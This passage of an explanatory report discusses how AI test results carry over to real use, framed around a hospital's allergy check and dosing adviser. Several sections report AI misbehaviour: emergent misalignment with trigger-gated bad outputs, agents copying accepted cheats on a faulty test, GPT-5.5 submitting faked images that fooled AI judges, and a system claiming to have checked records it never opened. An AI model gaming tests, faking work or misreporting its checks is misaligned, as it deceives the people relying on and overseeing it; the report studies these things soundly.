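where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve and s depends on the change. If s is 0.7, a model with 95 per cent accuracy before the change has about 87.5 per cent after it, and a model with 99 per cent has about 94.8. This is much more useful than the worst-case bounds from statistical theory, which only limit how far the two accuracies can differ. But somebody has to test many models under both conditions to find the line.

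Both findings can hold because Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared near-identical copies. Suppose the accuracies of all the models in a large study have a standard deviation of 15 points after a change, and those of models that tied beforehand have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as the image classifiers' did. A straight line predicting accuracy after the change from accuracy before it would account for about 97 per cent of the variation (1 − 2.4²/15² = 0.974), but it would not help a buyer choose between two models that tied.

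Whether the line holds also depends on the kind of change. On the tissue slides from *WILDS*, Miller and colleagues found no precise line. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent. Their theory predicts a line when the change is unrelated to what the models have learned and leaves the general pattern of variation in the data intact. They tested the second condition by adding random noise to photographs. The line accounted for 93 per cent of the variation when the noise varied in the same way as the photographs, but only 44 per cent when it did not. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better test scores do worse after the change.

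A hospital can't tell from its own 1,000 letters which of these situations it is in. To find out, it would have to score several models on letters from the neighbouring hospital, and if it had those letters, it could test the model it wants to use instead.

### Language models under changed conditions

Modern language models learn from far more varied data than these classifiers did, which might protect them. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on 128 examples of a task in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Then they tested it on seven other collections of such questions. The largest model in each family did as follows, where guessing would score 50:

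| Model | Questions like those in training (SNLI) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 69.6 |

The two models score almost the same on familiar questions and on MNLI, but OPT scores 16 points higher on SciTail and 20 points lower on PAWS. A buyer who had checked only one of those last two datasets would have chosen the wrong model for the other.

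Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a model that does unusually well after one change also does unusually well after another. They followed each model through its training and compared its score on each collection with the score predicted from its performance on familiar questions. The differences showed no general pattern. For the same two collections, they could rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another. The experiment covers one kind of task and models much weaker than today's, so the sizes of the drops may not apply to a current product. It still gives a reason to test several changes, because passing a test on one change did not reliably predict passing a test on another.

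Safety filters can lose accuracy in the same way. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies filters that detect malicious prompts, including a simple classifier that reads the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one, was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. It fell to 0.912 when the test prompts came from datasets kept out of training. The classifier therefore ranked about 4 pairs in 1,000 wrongly in the first test and 88 in the second. A hospital buying a filter with its model would want the result from the unfamiliar datasets.

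Tools also change. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to popular Python libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. All the changes came from versions released after December 2023, later than most of the models' training data. Each prompt described a change and asked for a working example. About three quarters of the examples at least tried to follow the description, and 42.55 per cent of those ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, 66.36 per cent ran, and asking the models to reason or check their work added about 11 points. The models are old, and without matching scores for the old libraries, the results can't show a drop in performance. But they do show that giving a model the right information doesn't guarantee that it will use it, which matters for a dosing adviser whose drug database has just changed.

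Even a change of layout may be enough, as in the formatting experiment that Zhao cites.

### A narrow fault that spreads

None of these experiments change the model itself. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) changed the model in one respect and tested it on other tasks. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

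It also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and harmful or illegal advice. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning they went against what its developers and users would want. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

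In *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that first reported the finding, Betley and colleagues ran several controls to find the cause of the misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for a computer security class. Since only the code's apparent purpose had changed, they suspect that the model learns from the intent the examples seem to express, as well as from their content.

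One explanation is that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues cite a team that found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code. Other teams found directions in a model's internal activity that they could use to strengthen or suppress the misaligned behaviour. Such a shared cause is close to the mechanism that would let the hospital reason from letters to doses, except that it spreads a fault rather than a skill. Betley and colleagues still regard the cause as an open question.

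The fault also spreads unevenly. When the researchers asked for answers as Python code, which resembled the training examples, the rate of misaligned answers rose, even in models that had seemed fine in ordinary conversation. They also trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model told to be evil, and its bad behaviour was strongest when they put their questions in the same format as those sequences. In another variant, the model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger, or who tested only in chat, could have approved these models.

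It is hard to say how often this happens outside a laboratory. Most of these experiments use training data written at least partly by another language model. In one follow-up that Betley and colleagues describe, at least 75 per cent of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, and a little further training on harmless examples notably reduced it. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers who substitute fine-tuning for ordinary training can measure the wrong effect. In privacy research, for instance, fine-tuning shows a model the same examples repeatedly, so it tends to overstate how much the model would memorise from seeing them once. Training only on insecure code might similarly overstate what a few bad examples would do.

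Some evidence comes from more realistic training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises a 2025 study in which Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from its own production environments. Some of the models learned reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading, and then also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Anthropic could prevent this spread by adding a line to the training prompt that said such hacking was acceptable. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes Anthropic's hypothesis that models learn from earlier training data to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission removes the association. The blogger thinks that a fix which depends on a prompt's wording is no fix. But the result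 agrees well with the security-class control, because in both experiments the same act led to wider misbehaviour only when it looked like misconduct.

### Cheating that carries over without retraining

Bad behaviour can also spread from one task to another while a model's weights stay fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that the instructions forbade. They could also report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

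Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. This effect was large, but it depended heavily on the conversation continuing. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39 per cent cheated, barely more than the 32 per cent who did so after an empty first record.

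In another experiment, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem. Vaid planted one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Nobody had marked any work in those networks as accepted, which may be part of the reason. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

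The habit therefore seems to depend mostly on the text in the agent's context. A hospital could limit this kind of spread by starting a new conversation for each job, though that would not fix a fault in the weights. But all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so it is uncertain whether an agent whose shortcut in a discharge letter was accepted would then take one in a dosing calculation.

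### Whether a tendency belongs to the model

The same experiments make it doubtful that a model has one fixed propensity to cheat. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents working in teams cheated when they had an empty record and their instructions left out that sentence. The ranking of models may also depend on the setting. Vaid cites other researchers who found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In Vaid's own tests, however, the OpenAI models copied cheats and the one Claude model, a later version, never did.

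Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured how much instructions can change a model's tendencies. They gave each model seven system prompts, ranging from a strong push in one direction to a strong push in the other, and estimated the resulting tendency. For most combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the push and the estimated tendency was at least 0.9. Exceptions included a model called Nemo, which hardly responded to prompts about introversion (0.12). Models also differed without a system prompt, and one version of Llama took far more risks than the rest.

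So the weights influence a model's tendencies, but the system prompt can often override them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tried to predict which questions models would get right on benchmarks not used to train their predictor. When the predictor used ratings of the tendencies each question called for, as well as the abilities it required, its AUC rose by an average of 0.019. AUC improved for 10 of the 12 models, so tendencies help predict performance across tasks, but only a little.

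The hospital's result about bluffing applies to the letter-reading system with the instructions it had during the test. If the complaints office tells the same model to be warm and never leave a question unanswered, its staff have to measure bluffing again.

### Whether a bad result says more than a good one

Many people would treat a single serious lapse as a warning about everything else a system does, while giving it little general credit for a clean record. A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let g be the share of models with a general fault, f the chance that such a model fails a test in one use, and n the chance that any other model fails because of some narrow problem. After a failure,

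$$P(\text{general fault}) = \frac{g f}{g f + (1-g)\,n}$$

Suppose 10 per cent of models have a general fault, which shows up in a given test 30 per cent of the time. If only 2 per cent of the other models fail the test, a failure raises the probability of a general fault from 10 to about 63 per cent, while a pass lowers it only to about 7. A failure is more informative than a pass here because narrow faults are rare. If 30 per cent of the other models also failed, the probability after a failure would still be 10 per cent, and the tester would have learned nothing about other uses.

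Models often fail one test of ability and do well on others. OPT 30B was at chance on PAWS but scored 86 per cent on MNLI. A model that doesn't know about a new version of a Python library may be excellent at everything else. In tests of ability, a success is often more informative than a failure, since a failure may only mean that the prompt was poor.

Emergent misalignment supports the asymmetry for propensities, but some bad behaviour stays narrow even there. Betley and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The second group did comply, which is a serious fault, but didn't show the same broad misalignment as the first. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, yet they gave harmful answers to innocent ones. They would therefore have passed a test of refusals that the models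 with the narrower fault would have failed.

Researchers in these experiments also start with a fault they introduced themselves, then measure how far it spreads. The hospital has to reason in the other direction, from a fault it has found to an unknown cause. It would need to know how often ordinary models have each kind of fault (g and n in the formula), and researchers can't learn that by training a model to misbehave.

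The hospital can still improve its estimate by finding out why a failure happened. If the system missed an allergy because one doctor writes "pen." for penicillin, the fault is probably confined to abbreviations, and staff can test a few hundred more. But if the system reported checking the patient's earlier records when it had never opened them, it could easily do the same with a drug database, and the hospital has good reason to stop using the dosing adviser until someone has checked for this.

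## What happened when tested models met real users and real work

An AI dosing adviser could pass every test the hospital sets and still do badly on the ward. Staff write complete questions for the test and a pharmacist marks the answers, whereas on the ward a hurried doctor decides what to type and what to do with the reply. Several research groups have compared models' test results with what happened once ordinary people wrote the inputs or professionals judged the outputs. Some of the largest gaps they found were in cases where the model was tested and used for the same purpose.

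### Members of the public with symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two scenarios, choose a response and name the conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their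 own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right response about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than theirs. The models therefore didn't help people on either measure, although anyone who had tested only the models would have expected them to help a great deal.

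In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, partly because users had not told them enough. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important information in their first message, and only 7 of them added more later. Even when the models did mention a relevant condition, at best about half of users put one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7 per cent were relevant, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

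The models made mistakes too. Two users described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from US medical licensing questions. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models, and in several cases the score was above 80 per cent while user accuracy was below 20 per cent. They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well in different scenarios. A hospital that tests its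 dosing adviser on simulated doctors could be misled in the same way.

The gap between the models and their users may be somewhat overstated. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be correct than a participant who listed one or two. This doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, who were also people writing short lists. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act, and somebody with a real headache might describe it more carefully or panic.

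Medical training does not always close the gap. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

The hospital's allergy check avoids the problem of incomplete messages, because no user types anything. But a correct warning protects a patient only if the doctor acts on it, and the test on 1,000 letters did not measure whether doctors would.

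### Exam questions and hospital notes

Exam scores can also mislead when no patient is involved. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, compared MedQA with the records of a large academic medical centre. For each exam question, they found ten clinical notes in which the doctor's assessment and plan included the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis. They then measured each model's accuracy on the real cases, both overall and when it had answered the matching exam question correctly.

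| Model | Exam questions right | Real cases right | Real cases right, where it got the exam question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |

Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between performance on the exam and on real cases modest, but across these seven models it works out at about −0.06, so a buyer could not have used the exam to choose between them. Seven models are too few to measure a correlation well, though a strong positive one would probably have been visible.

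The last column is a little more encouraging. For five of the seven models, the success rate on cases matching a correctly answered exam question was 8 to 14 points above the model's overall rate. So an exam answer is some evidence of whether a model can use the same knowledge in practice, but it is weak evidence, because most models still got the real case wrong more often than right after answering the exam question correctly.

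Some of the difference probably comes from the format, since the exam lists possible answers and the models' exam scores fell as the researchers added more choices. Real notes also contain many more medical details than exam questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision. GPT-4 often gave no answer on real notes, so its 28 per cent reflects how often it declined as well as what it knows, and a different prompt might have raised it considerably. All these models are now old, and current ones would no doubt do better on both measures, but that alone wouldn't make the exam a better predictor.

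### Code that passes its tests

Much of a model's programming work can be checked automatically, which should make coding benchmarks more trustworthy. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used one, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model proposes a code change (a patch) and succeeds if the patch passes tests based on the original human fix. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the patch before it goes into the software.

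METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches written by AI, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. When they reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68 per cent, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A rate of 34 per cent, for example, counts as 50. The automatic scores were on average 24 points higher than these adjusted approval rates.

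Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check for one particular fix, so they can reject other valid ones. To check for this, METR had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, and found valid patches for only 1 problem in 27.

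METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different today.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports an earlier, smaller comparison, in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but each would still have needed about 26 minutes of human work, mainly to add missing tests and documentation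 and to fix the formatting.

The 38 per cent success rate suggests that METR's benchmark result did carry over to new tasks. On the benchmark, the same model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour. The real tasks were slightly longer and came from projects outside the benchmark, and the success rate was only slightly lower, although with 18 tasks the margin of error was 19 points either way. The benchmark was therefore a reasonable forecast of how the model would do on new tasks scored with automatic tests, but a bad forecast of whether anyone could use the code.

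A hospital may therefore need a new test when the standard for success changes, even if the task doesn't. The allergy check got its perfect score on yes-or-no answers. If doctors later want it to write a sentence for the patient's record, it will read the same letters for the same purpose, but somebody will have to check whether its sentences are fit for the record.

### Whole projects for paying clients

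Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a client pays for the finished product. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. Freelancers supplied the client's original instructions, the files they had worked from and the finished work. Half of the projects took them more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each AI product with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that met this standard.

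In October 2025, Manus, the best agent, scored 2.5 per cent on the freelance projects. Results on narrower tests would have led one to expect a much higher score. A few months earlier, METR had reported that the leading models scored 70 to 75 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and Mazeika and colleagues cite another benchmark on which models were close to human level at office tasks such as writing and web search. On the freelance projects, the agents often failed in more basic ways, such as producing an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. About 36 per cent of their submissions were incomplete, and 18 per cent had corrupted files.

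Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives its results next to those of three other recent models on the same projects and on several narrower tests:

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 31.4 |
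| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 56.3 |
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 83.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 |

The model that does best on the freelance projects also comes first on all four narrower tests, and the business test ranks the models in the same order as the projects. A buyer who wanted only the best of these models could have used any of the four. But the buyer could not have learned from any of them that Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. On the computer-use test, for example, the two are only 2 points apart.

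Part of the reason may be that a project, like a benchmark question made of ten sums, counts as a success only if every part is right. If a project has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 92.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes 21 per cent of projects. If it meets each one 95.6 per cent of the time, it completes 41 per cent. A gain of about 3 points on each requirement, which would look minor on a narrow test, nearly doubles the number of finished projects. Real requirements are not independent and clients forgive some omissions, but the calculation shows how a model could score well on narrow tests for a long time while finishing few projects, and then quickly start finishing many more.

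Part of the rise since 2025 came from better setups and larger budgets. 凤凰网 describes an update in July 2026, when Fable 5 scored 16.1 per cent. By then, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, listed the faults and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models. The difference between scores from different dates therefore reflects changes to the whole system, not only improvements in the models.

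In the same update, the organisers tried to replace the human evaluators with AI judges, which they had calibrated on older models. The judges ranked the new models roughly correctly but overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D object, and an evaluator could detect this only by opening the 3D file. The calibration on older models therefore didn't hold for newer ones. The same problem could arise if, to save money, a model replaced pharmacists in marking another model's answers.

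Other tests based on real work give similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average, which does not mean they could do 65 per cent of the jobs. Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of employees.

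Mazeika and colleagues' freelance index is broad, but it leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, so it would not reveal the kind of breakdown that Bean and colleagues found. Its average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Even in 2025, agents matched professionals on some sound editing, logo design and report writing while failing at most other things. The 2.5 per cent average is therefore of little use to someone who needs a logo, and success at logo design is weak evidence that an agent can draw a building plan.

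### How users generalise for themselves

Most people who use a model never read benchmark results. They try it on a few tasks and infer what else it can do. In 2024, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people how a model or a person had done on one question and asked how likely that model or person was to get another right. From about 19,000 judgments across 79 kinds of task, they found that people generalise consistently enough for a computer program to predict which successes would lead them to expect others. People also changed their minds more after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

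These habits can make a better model more dangerous. Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences. In an invented example, a weak model gives several poor answers early on, so a user trusts it with only 20 questions out of 100, and it gets 19 right. A stronger model makes a better impression, so the user trusts it with 90 questions. It gets 76 right, which means 14 errors instead of one.

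The stronger model is more useful if errors do little harm, because it provides 57 more right answers. But if each wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right answer does good, the weak model has a net value of 19 − 5 × 1 = 14, and the stronger one 76 − 5 × 14 = 6. In that case the user is better off with the weak model, but only because they had learned from its visible failures when not to use it.

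The hospital has put its staff in the same position. After a few months without a single wrong allergy, a doctor has good reason to trust the system with letters, and it is natural to extend that trust to doses. If a junior colleague had read 1,000 letters perfectly, the doctor would probably be right to think them careful in general. Transcripts from the Oxford study suggest that some people judge models as they would a colleague. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to explain their decisions, one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another had held back a fact to check whether the model's suggestion fitted it, which is a much better way to decide whether to believe the model.

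A warning label may not stop staff from trusting the model on other tasks, since they base that trust on what they see it do. The hospital could instead show them some of the model's mistakes on doses before giving them access. If people do react more strongly to failures than to successes, a few realistic examples could work better than a long list of approved uses. But the examples could also make staff so suspicious that they ignore a correct allergy warning.

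### What trials and monitoring add

A benchmark measures a model's output, while a randomised trial measures the effect of having the model by comparing people who have it with similar people who don't. Bean and colleagues could have reported without a control group that people using GPT-4o often failed to identify a relevant condition, but they needed one to show that people using ordinary methods did better. A trial in early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although METR notes that leading models could complete 40 to 52 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified at the time.

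Some trials confirm that a system works. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a study of Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that suggests to human tutors what an expert teacher might do next. Tutors with access to it were more likely to use good techniques, such as asking a guiding question, and their students mastered more of the material. The gains were largest for students whose tutors had low ratings. The system's suggestions therefore helped in real lessons as well as on paper. But as Thomas and colleagues point out, the study did not connect particular techniques with particular gains, so it is hard to know which suggestions would help in another subject.

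Trials need to be large, however, when the errors that matter are fairly rare. Suppose doctors prescribe a wrong dose 2 per cent of the time and the hospital hopes that its adviser will halve that rate. The hospital needs about 2,300 prescriptions with the adviser and 2,300 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which raises the number to about 3,900 in each group. The hospital would probably have to assign whole wards to each group, since doctors might otherwise share the adviser's answers with colleagues on the same ward who are in the control group. It would then need still more prescriptions, because those from the same ward tend to resemble each other.

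By the time a trial ends, the supplier may have replaced the model. In a pilot study described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. A trial that had compared Opus 4.6 with no AI would have given a badly outdated estimate of how much AI helps someone using Fable 5, even on the same task.

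Under the guidelines for AI trials, researchers should therefore state which people, tasks, settings and model versions their findings are meant to cover, and treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration. Few researchers have tested how far such findings extend. Thomas and colleagues looked for an educational AI system with evidence that its results held in other settings, and found none.

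The Oxford study has the same limitation, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and all three models are now far behind the best. Newer models may ask for details that users leave out, in which case much of the loss would disappear. But the participants' habits have probably changed much less than the models have. A tester could reasonably disregard the study's percentages and still expect users to leave things out.

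Monitoring a system after it goes into service can track these changes as they happen. It also catches failures that are too rare to show up reliably in a trial. If the adviser gives a dangerous dose once in 5,000 answers, a trial with 2,300 answers will most likely contain none, while a hospital that asks it 50,000 questions a year can expect about ten. To notice them, the hospital would need a pharmacist to check a random sample of answers every week and follow up whenever a doctor overrides the adviser. Medical device regulators already rely on this kind of monitoring.

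Monitoring also reveals changes in the work itself. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that clients are combining skills in new ways as AI use grows. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are fixed, so they may resemble the market less over time. A dosing adviser could likewise change the work it receives if doctors begin to work out the easy doses themselves and send it only the difficult ones. Its error rate would then rise even though the model had not changed, and the hospital's original test questions would not show the increase.

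Monitoring lacks a comparison. If wrong doses fall by half in the year after the hospital introduces the adviser, the cause could be the adviser, a new pharmacist or a change in the patients. The hospital can get some of the benefits of both methods by introducing the adviser on a few randomly chosen wards at a time and recording doses on every ward from the start. It can introduce each new version the same way, with the old version as the control.

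## Safety arguments written for one use

Before the hospital uses its dosing adviser on even a few wards, somebody has to decide that the evidence is good enough. That evidence may include a test on old questions, a small trial and a monitoring plan, none of which is enough alone. In nuclear power, aviation and several other industries, developers write a safety case, which sets out the reasoning that connects such evidence to the decision. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Critics had complained that companies only had to obey design rules, which gave them little reason to work out how their own systems might fail.

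A safety case has four parts: a scope, which specifies the system and the setting; an objective, which defines "safe enough"; an argument, which breaks the objective into smaller claims; and evidence for those claims. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues stress that the conclusion must be about outcomes, so "we tested it with the best available methods" can serve only as evidence.

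*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to turn a broad claim into one that somebody can check. The writer can split the claim into parts, which works only if the list of parts is complete, or replace it with a claim about something similar. The hospital does the second when it replaces "the system rarely misses an allergy on the wards" with "the system missed none in last year's letters". This depends on a side-claim that last year's letters represent the ones on the wards. The writer also lists *defeaters*, which are reasons why the evidence might not support the claim, and tries to answer them.

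### A short case for the allergy check

The danger is that the allergy check misses an allergy and a doctor who relies on it prescribes penicillin. Suppose the hospital decides that the check is safe enough if this happens, on average, less than once every two years.

Stating the danger this precisely exposes a weakness in the test. If only 100 of the 1,000 letters recorded an allergy, the system had only 100 chances to miss one. By the rule of three, the upper limit on missed allergies is then 3 per cent, ten times the limit on errors of all kinds. If 2,000 letters a year record an allergy, the system could miss 60 of them. Suppose doctors later want to give penicillin to 1 in 20 of these patients, and discover 9 in 10 of the missed allergies by asking the patient first. The expected number of wrong prescriptions is at most

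$$60 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.3 \text{ per year}$$

That is about one every three years, which meets the objective. The argument needs six premises, and they fare differently when a neighbouring hospital wants the same check or when staff start asking for doses:

| Premise | Evidence | Neighbouring hospital | Dosing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The serious danger is a missed allergy, since a false alarm does much less harm | Doctors and a pharmacist list what could go wrong | Holds | Fails: a dose can be too high, too low or for the wrong drug |
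| The system misses at most 3 per cent of allergies in letters like those tested | No misses in 100 letters | Holds | Fails: the test contained no dosing questions |
| Letters on the wards are like those tested | Staff drew the test letters at random from last year's | Fails until somebody compares the letters | Fails |
| The version and instructions in service are the ones tested | Supplier's contract and a log of settings | Holds if it copies the set-up | Fails: new instructions, perhaps a drug database |
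| 2,000 letters a year record an allergy, and doctors want to give penicillin to 1 in 20 of these patients | Hospital records | Fails until it counts its own | Fails: the figures are about penicillin |
| Doctors catch 9 in 10 missed allergies by asking the patient | An audit of prescriptions | Fails until it does its own audit | Fails: patients know their allergies but not their doses |

About half of the safety case still applies at the neighbouring hospital, and the table lists the work that remains. Almost none of it applies to doses, although the model's weights are the same. A model that read letters more accurately would not have helped, as the last row shows. The allergy check was safe partly because patients can correct it, and testing the model cannot give the hospital that protection for doses.

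That premise can also fail even if the use doesn't change. If doctors come to trust the check and ask only half as many patients, they catch 45 per cent of the missed allergies instead of 90. The expected number of wrong prescriptions then rises to 1.65 a year, more than three times the limit, even though the system works as it did in the test.

The hospital also has to deal with defeaters. Perhaps all 100 letters used the word "penicillin", in which case the test provides no evidence about a letter that names a particular penicillin, as in "amoxicillin gave him a rash". Staff could answer this by adding such letters to the test. Some doubt will remain about every premise, and it accumulates. If the hospital is 95 per cent sure of each of the six premises, and each could be wrong independently of the others, it should be only about 74 per cent sure that all six are true.

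It is hard to establish whether writing safety cases makes anything safer. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence either way, that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, and that critics think they give false assurance.

### One capability, every use

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have no single use to which they can limit a safety case. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case can instead cover widespread release, where many people use the system in open-ended ways. In their illustration, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year that it causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

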